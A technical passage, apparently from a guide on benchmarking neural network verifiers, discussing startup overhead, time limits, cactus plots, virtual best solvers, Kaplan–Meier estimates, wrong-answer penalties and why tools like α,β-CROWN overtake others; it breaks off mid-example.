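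Startup time is also a poor guide to whether a verification method is promising, because developers may be able to reduce it without changing the method. CORA's overhead fell by almost ten seconds in a year even though it still runs in MATLAB. Researchers testing whether a new way of computing bounds helps have good reason to exclude differences in startup time.

But users have to wait for the whole run, including startup. Konstantin Kaulen's preliminary experiment with α,β-CROWN had 60,000 runs. If each run had started the tool afresh, at 6 seconds per start, startup alone would have taken 100 hours, which corrected times would not include. Developers who check a few properties after every round of training would also notice whether a tool starts in 1 second or 14.

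Batching removes most of this overhead because the tool starts only once for many questions. MATLAB's interface to α,β-CROWN allows this. In an example in MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions*, one call checks 20 images of handwritten digits, with a warning that starting and configuring Python may take a few minutes. If startup takes three minutes, it adds 9 seconds per image in a batch of 20 and 0.18 seconds in a batch of 1,000, compared with 180 seconds per image if the tool restarts for each one.

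Whether to subtract the overhead thus depends partly on how people will use the tool. Corrected times are closer to what users will experience if they run large batches, while raw times are closer if they ask isolated questions. VNN-COMP runs its instances one at a time, but in both 2025 and 2026 its organisers listed a batch-processing mode among their ideas for future competitions. A comparison with a short limit should publish the raw times and the overheads separately, so that readers can choose whether to apply the correction. The choice will rarely matter when the limit is an hour.

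### Tools that schedule their work by the limit

VNN-COMP passes the time limit to each tool's script along with the network and the property. A tool can therefore adapt its strategy to the limit, for example by spending longer computing tight bounds when it has an hour than when it has a minute.

α,β-CROWN did this in 2021 on some benchmarks. Before branch and bound, it used mixed-integer programming, a form of exact optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, such a variable records whether a ReLU's input is positive or negative. The solver computes the tightest possible range for the input of one ReLU at a time, which is slow but makes the later bounds better. According to the developers' description in Bak and colleagues, the tool refined as many ReLUs in this way as it could "within the timeout budget", used α-CROWN for the rest, and then started branch and bound.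 A longer limit could therefore change what the tool did early in the run as well as how long it kept going.

Other time settings don't depend on the limit. MathWorks documents two for α,β-CROWN, which apply when branch and bound splits the input region. One sets the number of seconds before the tool switches to a bounding method that needs more computation, by default α-CROWN. The other sets the number of seconds before it starts a PGD attack during the search. Both default to 10⁸ seconds, or about three years, so neither has any effect unless the user lowers it. If a user sets the first to 30 seconds, the tool switches at 30 seconds whether the limit is a minute or an hour. Many of the earlier stages run for a fixed number of iterations. The default attack takes 100 steps from each of 64 random starting points, and α-CROWN adjusts its slopes 100 times.

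NNV tests a fixed number of samples, then mostly switches to another method when one fails. The competition description doesn't mention any stage getting a set share of the time limit. A shorter limit should therefore cut off the end of NNV's run without changing the beginning, as long as its developers keep the same settings.

People also adapt tools to a time limit by hand. NNV's developers choose a different approach for each benchmark, and nnenum's developer adjusted some of its internal time limits for ACAS Xu in 2021. ERAN's developers described a drawback of fixed choices in its incomplete mode. The tool used the same approximations on every instance of a benchmark, so it could stop without an answer and with time to spare when a slower approximation might have worked.

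How a tool uses the time limit affects its results. For example, a hypothetical verifier might run an attack for 5 seconds, reserve 30% of the limit for mixed-integer refinement, and use the remaining time for branch and bound.

| Stage | Limit of 60 s | Limit of 3,600 s |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0–5 s | 0–5 s |
| Mixed-integer refinement | 5–23 s | 5–1,085 s |
| Branch and bound | 23–60 s | 1,085–3,600 s |

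On one instance, the tool finds a proof after 43 seconds under the short limit, because 18 seconds of refining bounds are enough for branch and bound to finish in another 20. Under the long limit, it is still refining bounds at 43 seconds and doesn't start branch and bound until 1,085 seconds. Someone who counted only the answers from the first 60 seconds of the one-hour results would record this instance as unsolved.

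Cutting off the one-hour results at 60 seconds can also credit the tool with a proof that it would not find in a real 60-second run. On another instance, 45 seconds of refinement prove the property without any branching, so the one-hour run succeeds after 50 seconds. With a 60-second limit, the refinement stops after 18 seconds, and branch and bound has to work with looser bounds and runs out of time.

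So cutting off a 3,600-second run at 60 seconds may not give the same results as running the tool with a 60-second limit. The cut-off results are still a useful approximation, and a good one for tools whose early stages don't depend on the limit. Even then, repeated runs may differ slightly, because attacks start from random points, and MathWorks lists α,β-CROWN's deterministic mode as slower and off by default. If the result at 60 seconds matters, it is safest to rerun the tools with that limit. If every run reaches its limit, this takes a sixtieth as long as the one-hour runs.

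### A checklist for timing runs

1. Set the limit in wall-clock time, and record CPU time as well.
2. State whether the timed part includes loading, format conversion and GPU acquisition, and apply the same rule to every tool.
3. Let an external script enforce the limit, and reject answers that arrive after it.
4. At the end of each run, stop every process that the run started, and check that the GPU's memory is free.
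5. Fix the number of cores and the amount of memory for each run. Runs side by side can slow each other down, even on separate cores, if they share a cache or a GPU.
6. Isolate the runs from one another. Wendler and colleagues found a software verifier whose start script ended every running copy of three solvers, including any that belonged to other runs.
7. Start each run with clean directories. In another case from Wendler and colleagues, stored files made a tool start 10 seconds more slowly on some machines, and its developers did not know. Stored results can also make later runs faster: SobolBox, for instance, keeps output bounds that it has already computed. Clear such files or state that the tools may reuse them.
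8. Measure startup several times on a trivial network, separately for CPU and GPU modes, and publish the raw running times beside any corrected ones.
9. Record both the limit that the tool received and the time at which the script would have stopped it. They differ if the script adds the overhead to the limit.
10. Ask the developers, or check the documentation, whether the tool changes its schedule with the limit. If it does, rerun at least a random sample of instances at any shorter limit for which you report results.

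## Drawing a cactus plot and reading it beside a solved-count table

The runs give a running time and an outcome for each tool on every instance. A solved-count table reports how many instances each tool solved within the time limit. A cactus plot uses the same results to show the count at every shorter limit as well, so readers can see whether the tools' ranking changes with the limit.

### From running times to a curve

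For a given tool, let S(T) be the number of instances it solves in at most T seconds. Unsolved runs do not count toward S(T), however large T is. As T grows, S(T) rises each time T reaches the running time of a solved instance and stays level in between.

The following table gives invented running times for tools A and B from the earlier ten-instance example, with a limit of 3,600 seconds per instance.

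| Instance | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 s | 8 s |
| 2 | 1 s | 9 s |
| 3 | 1 s | Timeout |
| 4 | 2 s | 8 s |
| 5 | 2 s | 12 s |
| 6 | 3 s | 10 s |
| 7 | Unknown | 20 s |
| 8 | Unknown | 60 s |
| 9 | Unknown | 200 s |
| 10 | Unknown | 900 s |

A tool's curve plots its k-th shortest solving time against k, leaving out unsolved runs. Tool A's sorted times are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 seconds, so its curve has six points, from (1, 1) to (6, 3). Tool B's are 8, 8, 9, 10, 12, 20, 60, 200 and 900 seconds, so its curve has nine points, from (1, 8) to (9, 900). The web page for the SAT Competition's *SAT 2007 Competition Phase 2* explains that a point (x, y) on such a plot means that the solver can solve x instances when it has y seconds for each. Reading both curves at six times gives the following counts.

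| Time limit T | S(T) for A | S(T) for B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 6 | 0 |
| 10 s | 6 | 4 |
| 20 s | 6 | 6 |
| 60 s | 6 | 7 |
| 300 s | 6 | 8 |
| 3,600 s | 6 | 9 |

The tools tie at 20 seconds, and B leads from 60 seconds onwards. A solved-count table at a single limit contains only one of these rows. It would show A ahead by 6 to 4 at a limit of 10 seconds, a tie at 30 seconds, or B ahead by 9 to 6 at an hour. Each table would be correct, but none would show that the ranking depends on the limit.

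The plot can also hide the crossover if each curve stops at the tool's last solved instance. A's curve would then end at 3 seconds, while B's would lie above it for the first six instances and continue to the right, so the two would never meet. Extending A's curve straight up from its last point to the time limit shows that A solved nothing more in the remaining time, and B's curve meets this extension at 20 seconds.

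A table can include details that a single curve leaves out, such as how many of the solved instances were proofs and how many were counterexamples. Many verifiers start with an attack, which searches for counterexamples, so a curve that rises quickly may consist mostly of counterexamples. The organisers of the 2007 SAT Competition handled this by drawing a separate plot for each kind of answer and each category of instances.

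### Four versions of the plot

People use the names "cactus plot" and "survival plot" loosely, so a graph's axes are a better guide than its name. The online note *Cactus plot / Survival plot* gives them as two names for one graph, although its writer suspects that one is the other with the axes swapped.

| Version | Horizontal axis | Vertical axis | Better tools lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cactus plot as constructed above | Number solved, k | k-th shortest time | Lower and further right |
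| Transposed cactus plot | Time limit, T | S(T) | Higher and further left |
| Cumulative-time plot | Number solved, k | Sum of the k shortest times | Lower and further right |
| Survival curve | Time limit, T | 1 − S(T)/N | Lower |

Here N is the total number of instances. A higher curve is better only on the transposed version. On the usual cactus plot, a high curve means that the tool takes a long time, and on a survival curve, that many instances remain unsolved. After an hour, A's survival curve is at 0.4 and B's is at 0.1.

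Dividing S(T) by N turns the transposed plot into an estimate of the probability that a tool solves an instance within time T. Maher, Ralphs and Shinano (2021), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of (Parallel) Branch-and-bound Algorithms*, say such comparisons aim to approximate the distribution of a tool's performance over a class of problems. If the ten instances were typical of their class, B would solve about 70% of similar instances within a minute. Maher and colleagues call the approximation rough at best, and with only ten instances it would be very rough.

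Cactus plots that show accumulated time are the easiest to misread. *Benchmarking Solvers, SAT-style* (Brain, Davenport and Griggio, 2017) describes a "survivor plot" with accumulated time on the horizontal axis and the number solved on the vertical axis. Its cactus plots can show either accumulated time or the time of the k-th instance. *A Generic Information Extraction System for String Constraints* (2022) also uses accumulated time in its cactus plot.

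For tool A, the accumulated times are 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10 seconds. For B they are 8, 16, 25, 35, 47, 67, 127, 327 and 1,227. B overtakes A at a limit of one minute per instance, which is enough for B to solve a seventh instance. That instance appears at 127 seconds on the accumulated scale, so a reader who took the axis for a time limit would think that B needs about two minutes per instance to overtake A.

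The accumulated time also excludes time spent on unsolved instances. B's curve ends at 1,227 seconds, but running B on all ten instances took 4,827 seconds, because the plot leaves out the hour that B spent on instance 3. The cumulative curve gives the time for the k instances that the tool solved fastest, and nobody knows in advance which those will be. For questions about the time limit, the plot should show the time per instance.

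### What the curves hide

A cactus plot doesn't show which instances each verifier solved. At 20 seconds, A and B have each solved six, but only five of these are the same. The sixth is instance 3 for A and instance 7 for B. After an hour, B has solved three more instances than A but still hasn't solved one that A solved in one second. Together they solve all ten. Brain and colleagues warn, for both of their constructions, that the curves of different solvers may be based on different problems.

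Sorting also makes it hard to tell where one tool has its advantage. *Learning Branching Heuristics for Propositional Model Counting* (2020) compares SharpSAT and Neuro#, two programs that count the solutions of logic formulas. Neuro# learns how to choose its next split. The paper uses cactus plots to show whether Neuro# gains more on easy or hard problems, which an average can't show, and it plots the number of splitting decisions instead of time. On one group of problems, Neuro# did better almost everywhere except near the 100th problem and on the three most difficult. But each program's results are sorted separately, so the 100th problem may be different for each program. In the invented example, the sixth point is instance 6 for A and instance 7 for B. To find out which tool is faster on a particular hard instance, one has to compare their times on that instance.

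The mix of benchmarks also affects the curves. A pooled plot weights every instance equally, while VNN-COMP weights every benchmark equally. Under the rules in Kaulen and colleagues, the tool with the most points on a benchmark scores 100 for it, and the others score proportionally less. If one benchmark has 1,000 easy instances and another has 50 hard ones, the easy benchmark supplies 1,000 of the 1,050 instances in a pooled plot, but each benchmark is worth at most 100 points in VNN-COMP.

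| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Total solved | Competition score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool P | 900 | 10 | 910 | 100 + 25 = 125 |
| Tool Q | 850 | 40 | 890 | 94.4 + 100 = 194.4 |

P's curve reaches further on the pooled plot, but Q clearly wins the competition. In VNN-COMP 2026, the safeNLP benchmark of text classifiers supplied 1,080 of the 3,618 instances, so one of thirty benchmarks would account for 30% of a pooled plot.

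The scale of the time axis determines which crossovers are easy to see. On a linear axis from 0 to 3,600 seconds, A's whole lead over B, the tie and the crossover would all fit into the first minute, which takes up 1.7% of the length. On a logarithmic axis from 1 to 3,600 seconds, 60 seconds lies exactly halfway and the crossover is easy to see. But the second half of the hour takes up only 8.5% of that axis, so a late crossover may be hard to see. Brain and colleagues plotted normally distributed running times on both scales and reached very different conclusions from the two graphs. They also admitted that one of their slides had been misleading because it rested on only 20 samples.

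Small differences are also hard to see on the count axis. If the axis fits 1,200 instances into 15 centimetres, a lead of two instances is a quarter of a millimetre wide. Close results are easier to read from the solved-count table, which should ideally have columns for several time limits.

Finally, the plot contains no information about what happens beyond the time limit. If the runs had stopped at 30 seconds, the plot would show two tools with six solved instances each, with A solving its last at 3 seconds and B at 20 seconds. A reader might suspect that B would solve more with extra time, but could not tell from the data that it would soon solve three more.

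### The virtual best solver

A curve for the virtual best solver shows how much the tools complement each other. This imaginary tool takes, on each instance, the time of the fastest real tool that solves it. For A and B, its times are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 20, 60, 200 and 900 seconds.

| Time limit | A | B | Virtual best solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 20 s | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 60 s | 6 | 7 | 8 |
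| 300 s | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| 3,600 s | 6 | 9 | 10 |

The gap at 20 seconds shows that the tied tools have solved different instances. The curve also suggests running A for up to 5 seconds and then starting B, which would solve all ten instances, the slowest in 905 seconds.

Davenport (2018), in *The Rôle of Benchmarking in Symbolic Computation*, uses two plots of solvers for formulas that contain arithmetic to explain what developers can learn from the gap between the virtual best solver and the best real one. In one plot, the virtual best solver solved nearly everything and did perhaps 20% better than the best real solver, so Davenport advises developers to borrow techniques from the other solvers. In the other plot, the virtual best solver was barely better and many problems remained unsolved, so Davenport advises developers to study those problems.

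Results for constraint solvers from CRIL, a French computer science laboratory, look more like Davenport's second case. The virtual best solver solved 190 of 242 instances, and the best real solver, cosoco-mini, solved 181. Combining all the solvers perfectly would add nine instances and leave 52 unsolved. The virtual best solver can't be slower than cosoco-mini on any instance, but it averaged 65.4 seconds per solved instance, compared with 42.5 for cosoco-mini, because its average includes the nine instances that cosoco-mini missed.

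People also count how often each tool is the fastest. In the example, A is fastest on six instances and B on four. Brain and colleagues cite a variation that counts how often a solver finishes within one second of the fastest, because smaller differences hardly matter when the limit is 800 seconds. This seems sensible for verifiers too, since small differences in startup time could otherwise decide which tool is fastest on easy instances.

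A gap between the individual tools and the virtual best solver can come from chance as well as from different strengths. Brain and colleagues consider a program that takes 1, 10 or 100 seconds with equal probability, or 37 seconds on average. Two independent copies, stopped as soon as either finishes, take 15 seconds on average, and three copies take 7. The virtual best solver built from these copies would look much faster than any of them, although they are all the same program. Verifiers whose attacks start from random points can produce some of this effect, and so can a comparison that includes several versions of one tool. Repeating some runs with different random seeds shows how much of the gap is due to chance.

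### Pooled benchmarks with different limits

Brix and colleagues combined the 2022 results of all eleven VNN-COMP tools into one cactus plot. The number of instances is on the horizontal axis, and time is on a logarithmic vertical axis from 0.01 to 1,000 seconds. A horizontal line marks five minutes, and each tool's curve meets it at the number of instances the tool solved within that time.

The tool might have solved more instances than its curve shows at 300 seconds if it had been given that long for every instance, because the limits varied. Each of the thirteen benchmarks, one of them unscored, had at most six hours in total, so together they had at most 280,800 seconds. The count axis extends to about 1,200 instances. With that many, the average limit was at most 234 seconds, so a large share of the instances must have had less than five minutes. If a run was stopped at 100 seconds,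 nobody knows whether the tool would have finished by 300.

The count therefore grows more slowly at long times partly because fewer runs are still going. In 2026, ignoring any allowance for startup, the safeNLP instances could not add to a tool's count after 20 seconds, which left 2,538 of the 3,618 instances. The ACAS Xu instances could not add to it after 116 seconds. On such a plot, a tool may seem to have reached its own limit when the organisers have stopped most of its runs.

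Differences between the curves below one second in the 2022 plot probably mean little, even though that range takes up 40% of the logarithmic axis. The organisers subtracted startup overhead that year, and Brix and colleagues say the measurement was noisy. The 2021 rules had treated all times below one second as equal.

Tools also enter different benchmarks. In 2022, each tool entered between 1 and 13, with an average of 7.3. In 2025, α,β-CROWN entered all 25, nnenum 12 and CORA 9. On a plot pooled over all the 2025 benchmarks, an instance that CORA never attempted would look the same as one it failed to solve. Such a plot measures both how many kinds of network a tool supports and how well it verifies them. To compare the methods alone, one would pool only the benchmarks that all the plotted tools entered.

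The Kaplan–Meier estimate is a standard statistical method for data with different cut-off times. Medical researchers use it when patients leave a study at different times. A run stopped at its limit is censored, meaning that its true running time is unknown but longer than the limit. At each time when the tool solves an instance, the estimated unsolved share is multiplied by 1 − d/n, where n is the number of runs still going just before that time and d is the number of those runs that ended in a solution at that time.

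Suppose a tool runs on ten instances, five with a time limit of 20 seconds and five with a limit of 200 seconds. It solves two from the first group, after 5 and 15 seconds, and three from the second, after 10, 50 and 100 seconds.

| Time | Event | Runs still going just before | Factor | Estimated share unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | One solved | 10 | 9/10 | 0.900 |
| 10 s | One solved | 9 | 8/9 | 0.800 |
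| 15 s | One solved | 8 | 7/8 | 0.700 |
| 20 s | Three reach their limit | 7 | None | 0.700 |
| 50 s | One solved | 4 | 3/4 | 0.525 |
| 100 s | One solved | 3 | 2/3 | 0.350 |
| 200 s | Two reach their limit | 2 | None | 0.350 |

The tool solved five of the ten instances, or 50%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is that it would solve 65% if every instance had 200 seconds. Of the four runs that continued past 20 seconds, half succeeded, so the method assumes that half of the three stopped runs would have succeeded too, which adds 1.5 instances to the five. When all instances have the same limit, the method adds nothing and the estimate equals S(T)/N.

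This assumption requires the limit to be independent of how long the run would have taken. Two runs that are both unfinished after 20 seconds must have the same chance of finishing by any later time if allowed to continue, even if one has a limit of 20 seconds and the other a limit of 200. VNN-COMP's rules give no reason to expect this, because proposers may consider difficulty when setting limits. Relusplitter's proposers, for example, gave harder instances more time.

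If the harder instances get more time, the runs stopped early are the easier ones, and the estimate tends to be too low. In the example, all three stopped runs might have succeeded by 200 seconds, which would make the true share 80%. The estimate can also be too high. On a benchmark of small networks, a tool might solve most instances in seconds and never solve the rest. The three stopped runs would then never have succeeded, and the true share would be 50%. The data alone can't show where the true share lies between 50% and 80%.

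The limits can be related to difficulty even if nobody intended it. The ACAS Xu limit followed from the six-hour cap, but all the instances concern one family of small networks. Past 116 seconds, a pooled Kaplan–Meier curve relies entirely on other networks. Drawing a separate plot for each benchmark, or for each group of instances with the same limit, avoids the assumption that limits are unrelated to difficulty. If a single plot is necessary, ending it at the shortest limit in the pool is safest. A curve that goes further should come with the range of possible values.

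Treating "unknown" as a censored run also makes the method fail. Suppose tool A returns "unknown" on its four unsolved instances after 2.5 seconds each. At that point it has solved five instances, and only one run is still going. When that run succeeds at 3 seconds, the factor is 0/1 and the estimated unsolved share falls to zero, even though A cannot solve the other four instances with its current settings. Runs that end in "unknown" should stay in the calculation as unsolved until the time limit.

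### Wrong answers and early "unknown"

If a cactus plot counts every definite answer, tools get credit for wrong ones. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) measured how often verifiers answer wrongly and how far into a run they do so. They built NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 instances in which neural networks, or parts of them, are written as C programs. They ran eight general software verifiers on these programs, and the checks covered the rounding errors that most neural network verifiers ignore. Each run could use up to 900 seconds of CPU time, 15 GB of memory and four cores.

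The researchers knew the right answer to each instance in advance, because they had built the network so that the answer followed from its design, had tested every possible input, or had a counterexample. They could therefore check every verdict, which the VNN-COMP organisers usually can't do. Across all the tools, 11% of runs ended in a correct answer and 3% in a wrong one. Results for four of the tools show how much this matters for a plot.

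| Tool | Correct | Wrong | All definite answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 492 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 162 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 197 | 715 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 14 | 898 |

If the plot counted all definite answers, Pinaka's curve would end 35 instances ahead of ESBMC's. With correct answers only, ESBMC leads by 47.

The error would be worst at short limits. Manino and colleagues found that almost all the wrong answers came in the first few seconds, while the correct ones were spread more evenly over the 900 seconds. A plot that counted wrong answers as solved would therefore show some tools rising steeply at the start because of their mistakes. Wrong answers can also distort the virtual best solver, since a quick wrong answer would beat every slower correct one. These results are for software verifiers, and neural network verifiers may well differ. VNN-COMP's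 logs could show whether their wrong answers come early too, at least for the mistakes the organisers caught.

A tool's count of correct answers may overstate what it can do. About half of the instances in NeuroCodeBench 2.0 are safe and the rest are unsafe, so a tool that guessed at random would be right about half the time. Manino and colleagues caution that some correct verdicts may be lucky guesses.

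More than half of the runs without an answer ended close to the 900-second limit, but almost a third ended in the first seconds. Many tools quickly reject programs that contain something they don't support. 2LS returned "unknown" on 894 of the 912 instances, and its logs show a check for mathematical functions such as the exponential. A longer limit wouldn't help with these instances. A cactus plot doesn't distinguish them from timeouts, because it omits both.

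The labels in the logs can also be misleading. CBMC had no recorded timeouts but 340 errors, because it returns an error code when it runs out of time. Someone who counted only the recorded timeouts would conclude that CBMC always finished within the 900-second limit. Manino and colleagues plotted separate time distributions for correct, wrong and inconclusive results. Drawing the same three curves for each tool would show whether its unsolved instances were rejected early or ran until the time limit.

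Brix and colleagues point out that when competition rules set a separate time limit for each instance, the best strategy is always to keep trying until the limit. A competition plot may therefore contain few early "unknown" answers, even from tools that could predict their own failures.

SV-COMP, the annual competition for software verifiers, uses score-based quantile plots to account for wrong answers. Time is on the vertical axis, as on a cactus plot, but the horizontal axis shows points. A tool's curve starts at the sum of its penalties, which is zero or negative. Each correct answer, from the fastest to the slowest, moves the curve right by the points it earned. The curve ends at the tool's total score.

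In VNN-COMP 2026, SobolBox had nine accepted proofs and two wrong answers on the image-generating networks. On a cactus plot of proofs alone, its curve would extend furthest to the right. On a score-based plot, its curve would start at −300 because of the wrong answers and reach only −210, behind a tool that answered nothing. Scores can fall much lower, as in SV-COMP 2026, where the tool Infer scored −131,447 in a category with a maximum of 23,331.

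The choice of penalty also affects these plots. VNN-COMP deducted 100 points for a wrong answer in 2022 and 150 in 2025. Suppose a correct answer earns 10 points, and one tool has 100 correct answers and six wrong ones, while another has 30 correct and none wrong. The first tool leads 400 to 300 under the 2022 penalty but trails 100 to 300 under the 2025 penalty. A table of correct and wrong answers beside the plot lets readers apply their own penalty.

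Score-based plots are less suited to checking short limits because each curve's starting point includes the penalties for every wrong answer in the full run. A wrong answer after 800 seconds moves a tool's whole curve to the left, including the part for the first minute. To find the score at 60 seconds, one has to recalculate the starting point using only the wrong answers given by that time. The correction would be small for the tools that Manino and colleagues tested, since nearly all their wrong answers came early.

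## Why one verifier overtakes another as the limit grows

A tool that solves little in the first few seconds can lead after an hour if it needs far fewer subproblems than its rivals. A simple model of a branch-and-bound run shows how this happens:

running time = setup + number of subproblems × cost per subproblem.

Setup covers startup overhead and any other work the tool does once per instance, such as computing the first bounds.

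### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark has thirty instances, one at each depth d from 1 to 30. A fast tool with loose bounds has to split down to depth d, which gives 2^d subproblems. It spends 0.01 seconds on each, after 1 second of setup. A second tool has tighter bounds and can close its branches at half that depth, so it handles only 2^(d/2) subproblems. But each one takes 0.05 seconds, and setup takes 6. The running times in seconds are

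fast tool: 1 + 0.01 × 2^d

tight-bound tool: 6 + 0.05 × 2^(d/2).

The fast tool's running time grows from 1.2 seconds at depth 4 to almost three hours at depth 20, while the other tool's grows from 6.2 seconds to 57 seconds.

| Time limit | Solved by the fast tool | Solved by the tight-bound tool |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | 8 | 0 |
| 7.2 s | 9 | 9 |
| 7.6 s | 9 | 10 |
| 60 s | 12 | 20 |
| 600 s | 15 | 27 |
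| 3,600 s | 18 | 30 |

The tight-bound tool leads from 7.6 seconds on. Each time the working time after setup doubles, the fast tool gets one level deeper and the tight-bound tool gets two levels deeper. The tight-bound tool's lead therefore grows until it has solved every instance, after 1,644 seconds. The fast tool would take 124 days to solve the deepest instance.

Most of the wait before the crossover comes from setup. If neither tool needed any, the tight-bound tool would lead from 0.28 seconds.

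The crossover also depends on the benchmark. If the benchmark had only the first eight instances, the fast tool would finish them all in 3.6 seconds, and the other would catch up at 6.8 seconds but never lead.

Real verifiers may change rank as the time limit grows for at least four reasons. An incomplete tool may run out of instances it can settle, or a strong tool may start slowly. Tighter bounds may help only on hard instances, and a tool that is good at finding counterexamples may lead until other tools have had time to finish their proofs.

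### Incomplete tools and slow starts

An incomplete tool's curve becomes flat once it has tried everything it can do. If the fast tool in the example gave up on every instance deeper than 8, it would never solve more than eight instances, however long the limit, and the tight-bound tool would pass it at 7.1 seconds. SuperSimple fits this pattern. It stops after α-CROWN, so more time would not have helped with the ACAS Xu instances it left unsolved in 2026, which were about half of them. It finished behind the complete tools, but the competition's counts come from a single limit, so they can't show whether it was ahead earlier. A complete tool's curve would also flatten if the tool ran out of memory on hard instances.

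Startup overhead moves a tool's whole curve to the right. On its own, it tends to produce an early crossover followed by a small lead. Suppose the second tool in the example had the same loose bounds as the first but processed subproblems twice as fast, so that it took 6 + 0.005 × 2^d seconds. It would take the lead at 11.1 seconds but never be ahead by more than one instance. At 600 seconds, the first tool would have solved 15 instances and the second 16, compared with 27 for the second when it has tighter bounds.

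Startup overheads in the 2025 competition differed by at most about 13 seconds. If a tool still trails when given 13 extra seconds, startup overhead can't be the reason. Differences in overhead may well determine which tool leads under a 20-second limit, but they are unlikely to explain why one tool overtakes another after several minutes.

Research papers are a poor source of evidence for crossovers caused by startup time, because their timings may exclude it. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN took 1.03 seconds on average on the easier ACAS Xu instances. In the same year, the competition organisers measured about 6 seconds of startup for that tool. The machines differed, but the gap suggests that the 1.03 seconds excludes most of the startup.

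Some setup happens before any run begins. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) compared several ways of choosing the next ReLU to split, including one that used a neural network the researchers first had to train. A cactus plot of verification times leaves out the training time, which matters to someone with only a few properties to check.

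### Tighter bounds and fewer subproblems

Several older experiments change the bounding method and keep the rest of the verifier largely the same, which makes them good tests of the model. De Palma and colleagues did this with BaBSR, a branch-and-bound method that picks each split by a quick estimate of how much it will improve the bound. They used three image classifiers (Base, Wide and Deep), with 100 properties for each and a limit of one hour. The table gives results for three of their bounding methods on the Base network. The time per subproblem is the average running time divided by the average number of subproblems, so it is only rough.

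| Bounding method | Average subproblems | Time per subproblem | Average running time | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass through the network (loosest) | 725,628 | 3 ms | 2,418 s | 66 |
| Proximal, an approximate solver on a GPU | 166,478 | 5 ms | 809 s | 20 |
| Gurobi, an exact commercial solver on six CPU cores (tightest) | 7,014 | 193 ms | 1,352 s | 25 |

The bounds that were fastest to compute did worst by a wide margin. Gurobi needed about 24 times fewer subproblems than Proximal, but each took about 40 times as long, and Proximal solved five more properties within the hour. Gurobi might overtake Proximal under a longer limit, but the experiment stopped too early to tell. Part of the difference in time per subproblem comes from the hardware, since the GPU handled 300 subproblems at once.

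*Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (2021) used the same three networks and the same limit. One of its methods, Big-M, computes fairly loose bounds quickly. Another uses Gurobi with cutting planes, which are extra constraints that tighten the bounds without excluding anything the network can do.

| Network | Big-M: average time | Big-M: timeouts | Gurobi with cuts: average time | Gurobi with cuts: timeouts |
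|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 827 s | 19 | 949 s | 15 |
| Wide | 534 s | 12 | 762 s | 6 |
| Deep | 253 s | 4 | 800 s | 2 |

Gurobi with cuts was slower on average but solved more properties on all three networks, which means that the two curves must cross. If each timeout counts as a full hour, the average running time equals the area under the survival curve up to one hour. Had Gurobi left no more properties unsolved than Big-M at every limit, its area could not have been larger. So it must have trailed at some shorter limit, and it led at one hour. (De Palma and colleagues state that they count timeouts this way, and the 2021 paper on sparse dual algorithms gives identical averages for the one tool that both papers took from the 2020 competition, so it appears to follow the same rule.)

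On the Base network, the properties that each method solved took an average of 176 seconds with Big-M and 481 with Gurobi. The number of subproblems fell from 68,582 with Big-M to 1,572 with Gurobi, as the model predicts for tighter bounds. These averages don't determine when the curves cross, but startup time is unlikely to be the reason they do.

The paper's own method, Active Set, computes similarly tight bounds with less computation by adding only some of the extra constraints. On the Base network it had 7 timeouts and averaged 422 seconds, so it beat both of the other methods at the one-hour limit. A combination that starts with Big-M and switches to Active Set for harder subproblems kept some of Big-M's speed on easy properties and lowered the average time on all three networks.

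The combined method can run for more iterations to tighten its bounds further. With 600 iterations per bound instead of 100, it was slower on easy properties and faster on hard ones. By the time limit, it had solved one more property on Base and on Deep, so the curves cross on those networks, though a difference of one property in a hundred could be chance. On Wide, both versions solved 97. With 1,650 iterations, it was slower on average than with 600 on all three networks and needed no fewer subproblems on any of them, so beyond some point extra iterations only add time.

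### Multi-neuron bounds and cutting planes

Later verifiers got tighter bounds by considering several ReLUs together. MN-BaB, from 2022, uses such bounds in branch and bound. GCP-CROWN adds cutting planes found by a commercial solver, while BICCOS infers them from subproblems that branch and bound has already solved. All three do extra computation aimed at reducing the number of splits, so it would not be surprising if they overtook a simpler tool only at longer time limits.

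The figures Zhou and colleagues collected don't prove that this happens. Their results below are for a small image classifier called CNN-A-Mix, with 200 images and a limit of 200 seconds. The average times cover solved images only.

| Tool | Solved | Average time when solved |
|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN, without cuts | 84 | 4.0 s |
| GCP-CROWN | 95 | 10.5 s |
| BICCOS | 96 | 9.0 s |

These results don't establish that the curves cross. β-CROWN may have been ahead early and the tools with cuts ahead late, but GCP-CROWN could also have matched β-CROWN on the first 84 images and then solved 11 harder ones in about 60 seconds each. That would give exactly the same average without its curve ever being behind. On another version of the classifier, CNN-A-Adv, the tools with cuts solved more images and had lower averages, so those results don't suggest an early disadvantage.

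The evidence for MN-BaB is weaker still. On oval22, a competition benchmark, it solved 19 instances in 137 seconds on average, while β-CROWN solved 20 in 29 seconds. MN-BaB's result comes from the 2022 competition and β-CROWN's from newer hardware, so even the comparison at the final limit is unreliable. VeriNet, which took part in the same competition as MN-BaB, solved 17 in 74 seconds. This would fit MN-BaB overtaking VeriNet late, but MN-BaB's average may be higher only because the two extra instances it solved were hard.

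### Clip-and-Verify

Zhou and colleagues tested Clip-and-Verify, a newer way to tighten bounds that is now part of α,β-CROWN. When branch and bound splits a ReLU or bounds the output, it also produces linear inequalities that describe which inputs still matter. Clip-and-Verify can use these to exclude the other inputs in two ways. Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box once, then updates the range of every ReLU over the smaller box. Complete clipping uses the inequalities separately for each ReLU it selects, which gives tighter ranges but takes longer.

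The authors illustrate the difference with a network that has two inputs, x₁ between −1 and 2 and x₂ between −2 and 1. Its output is

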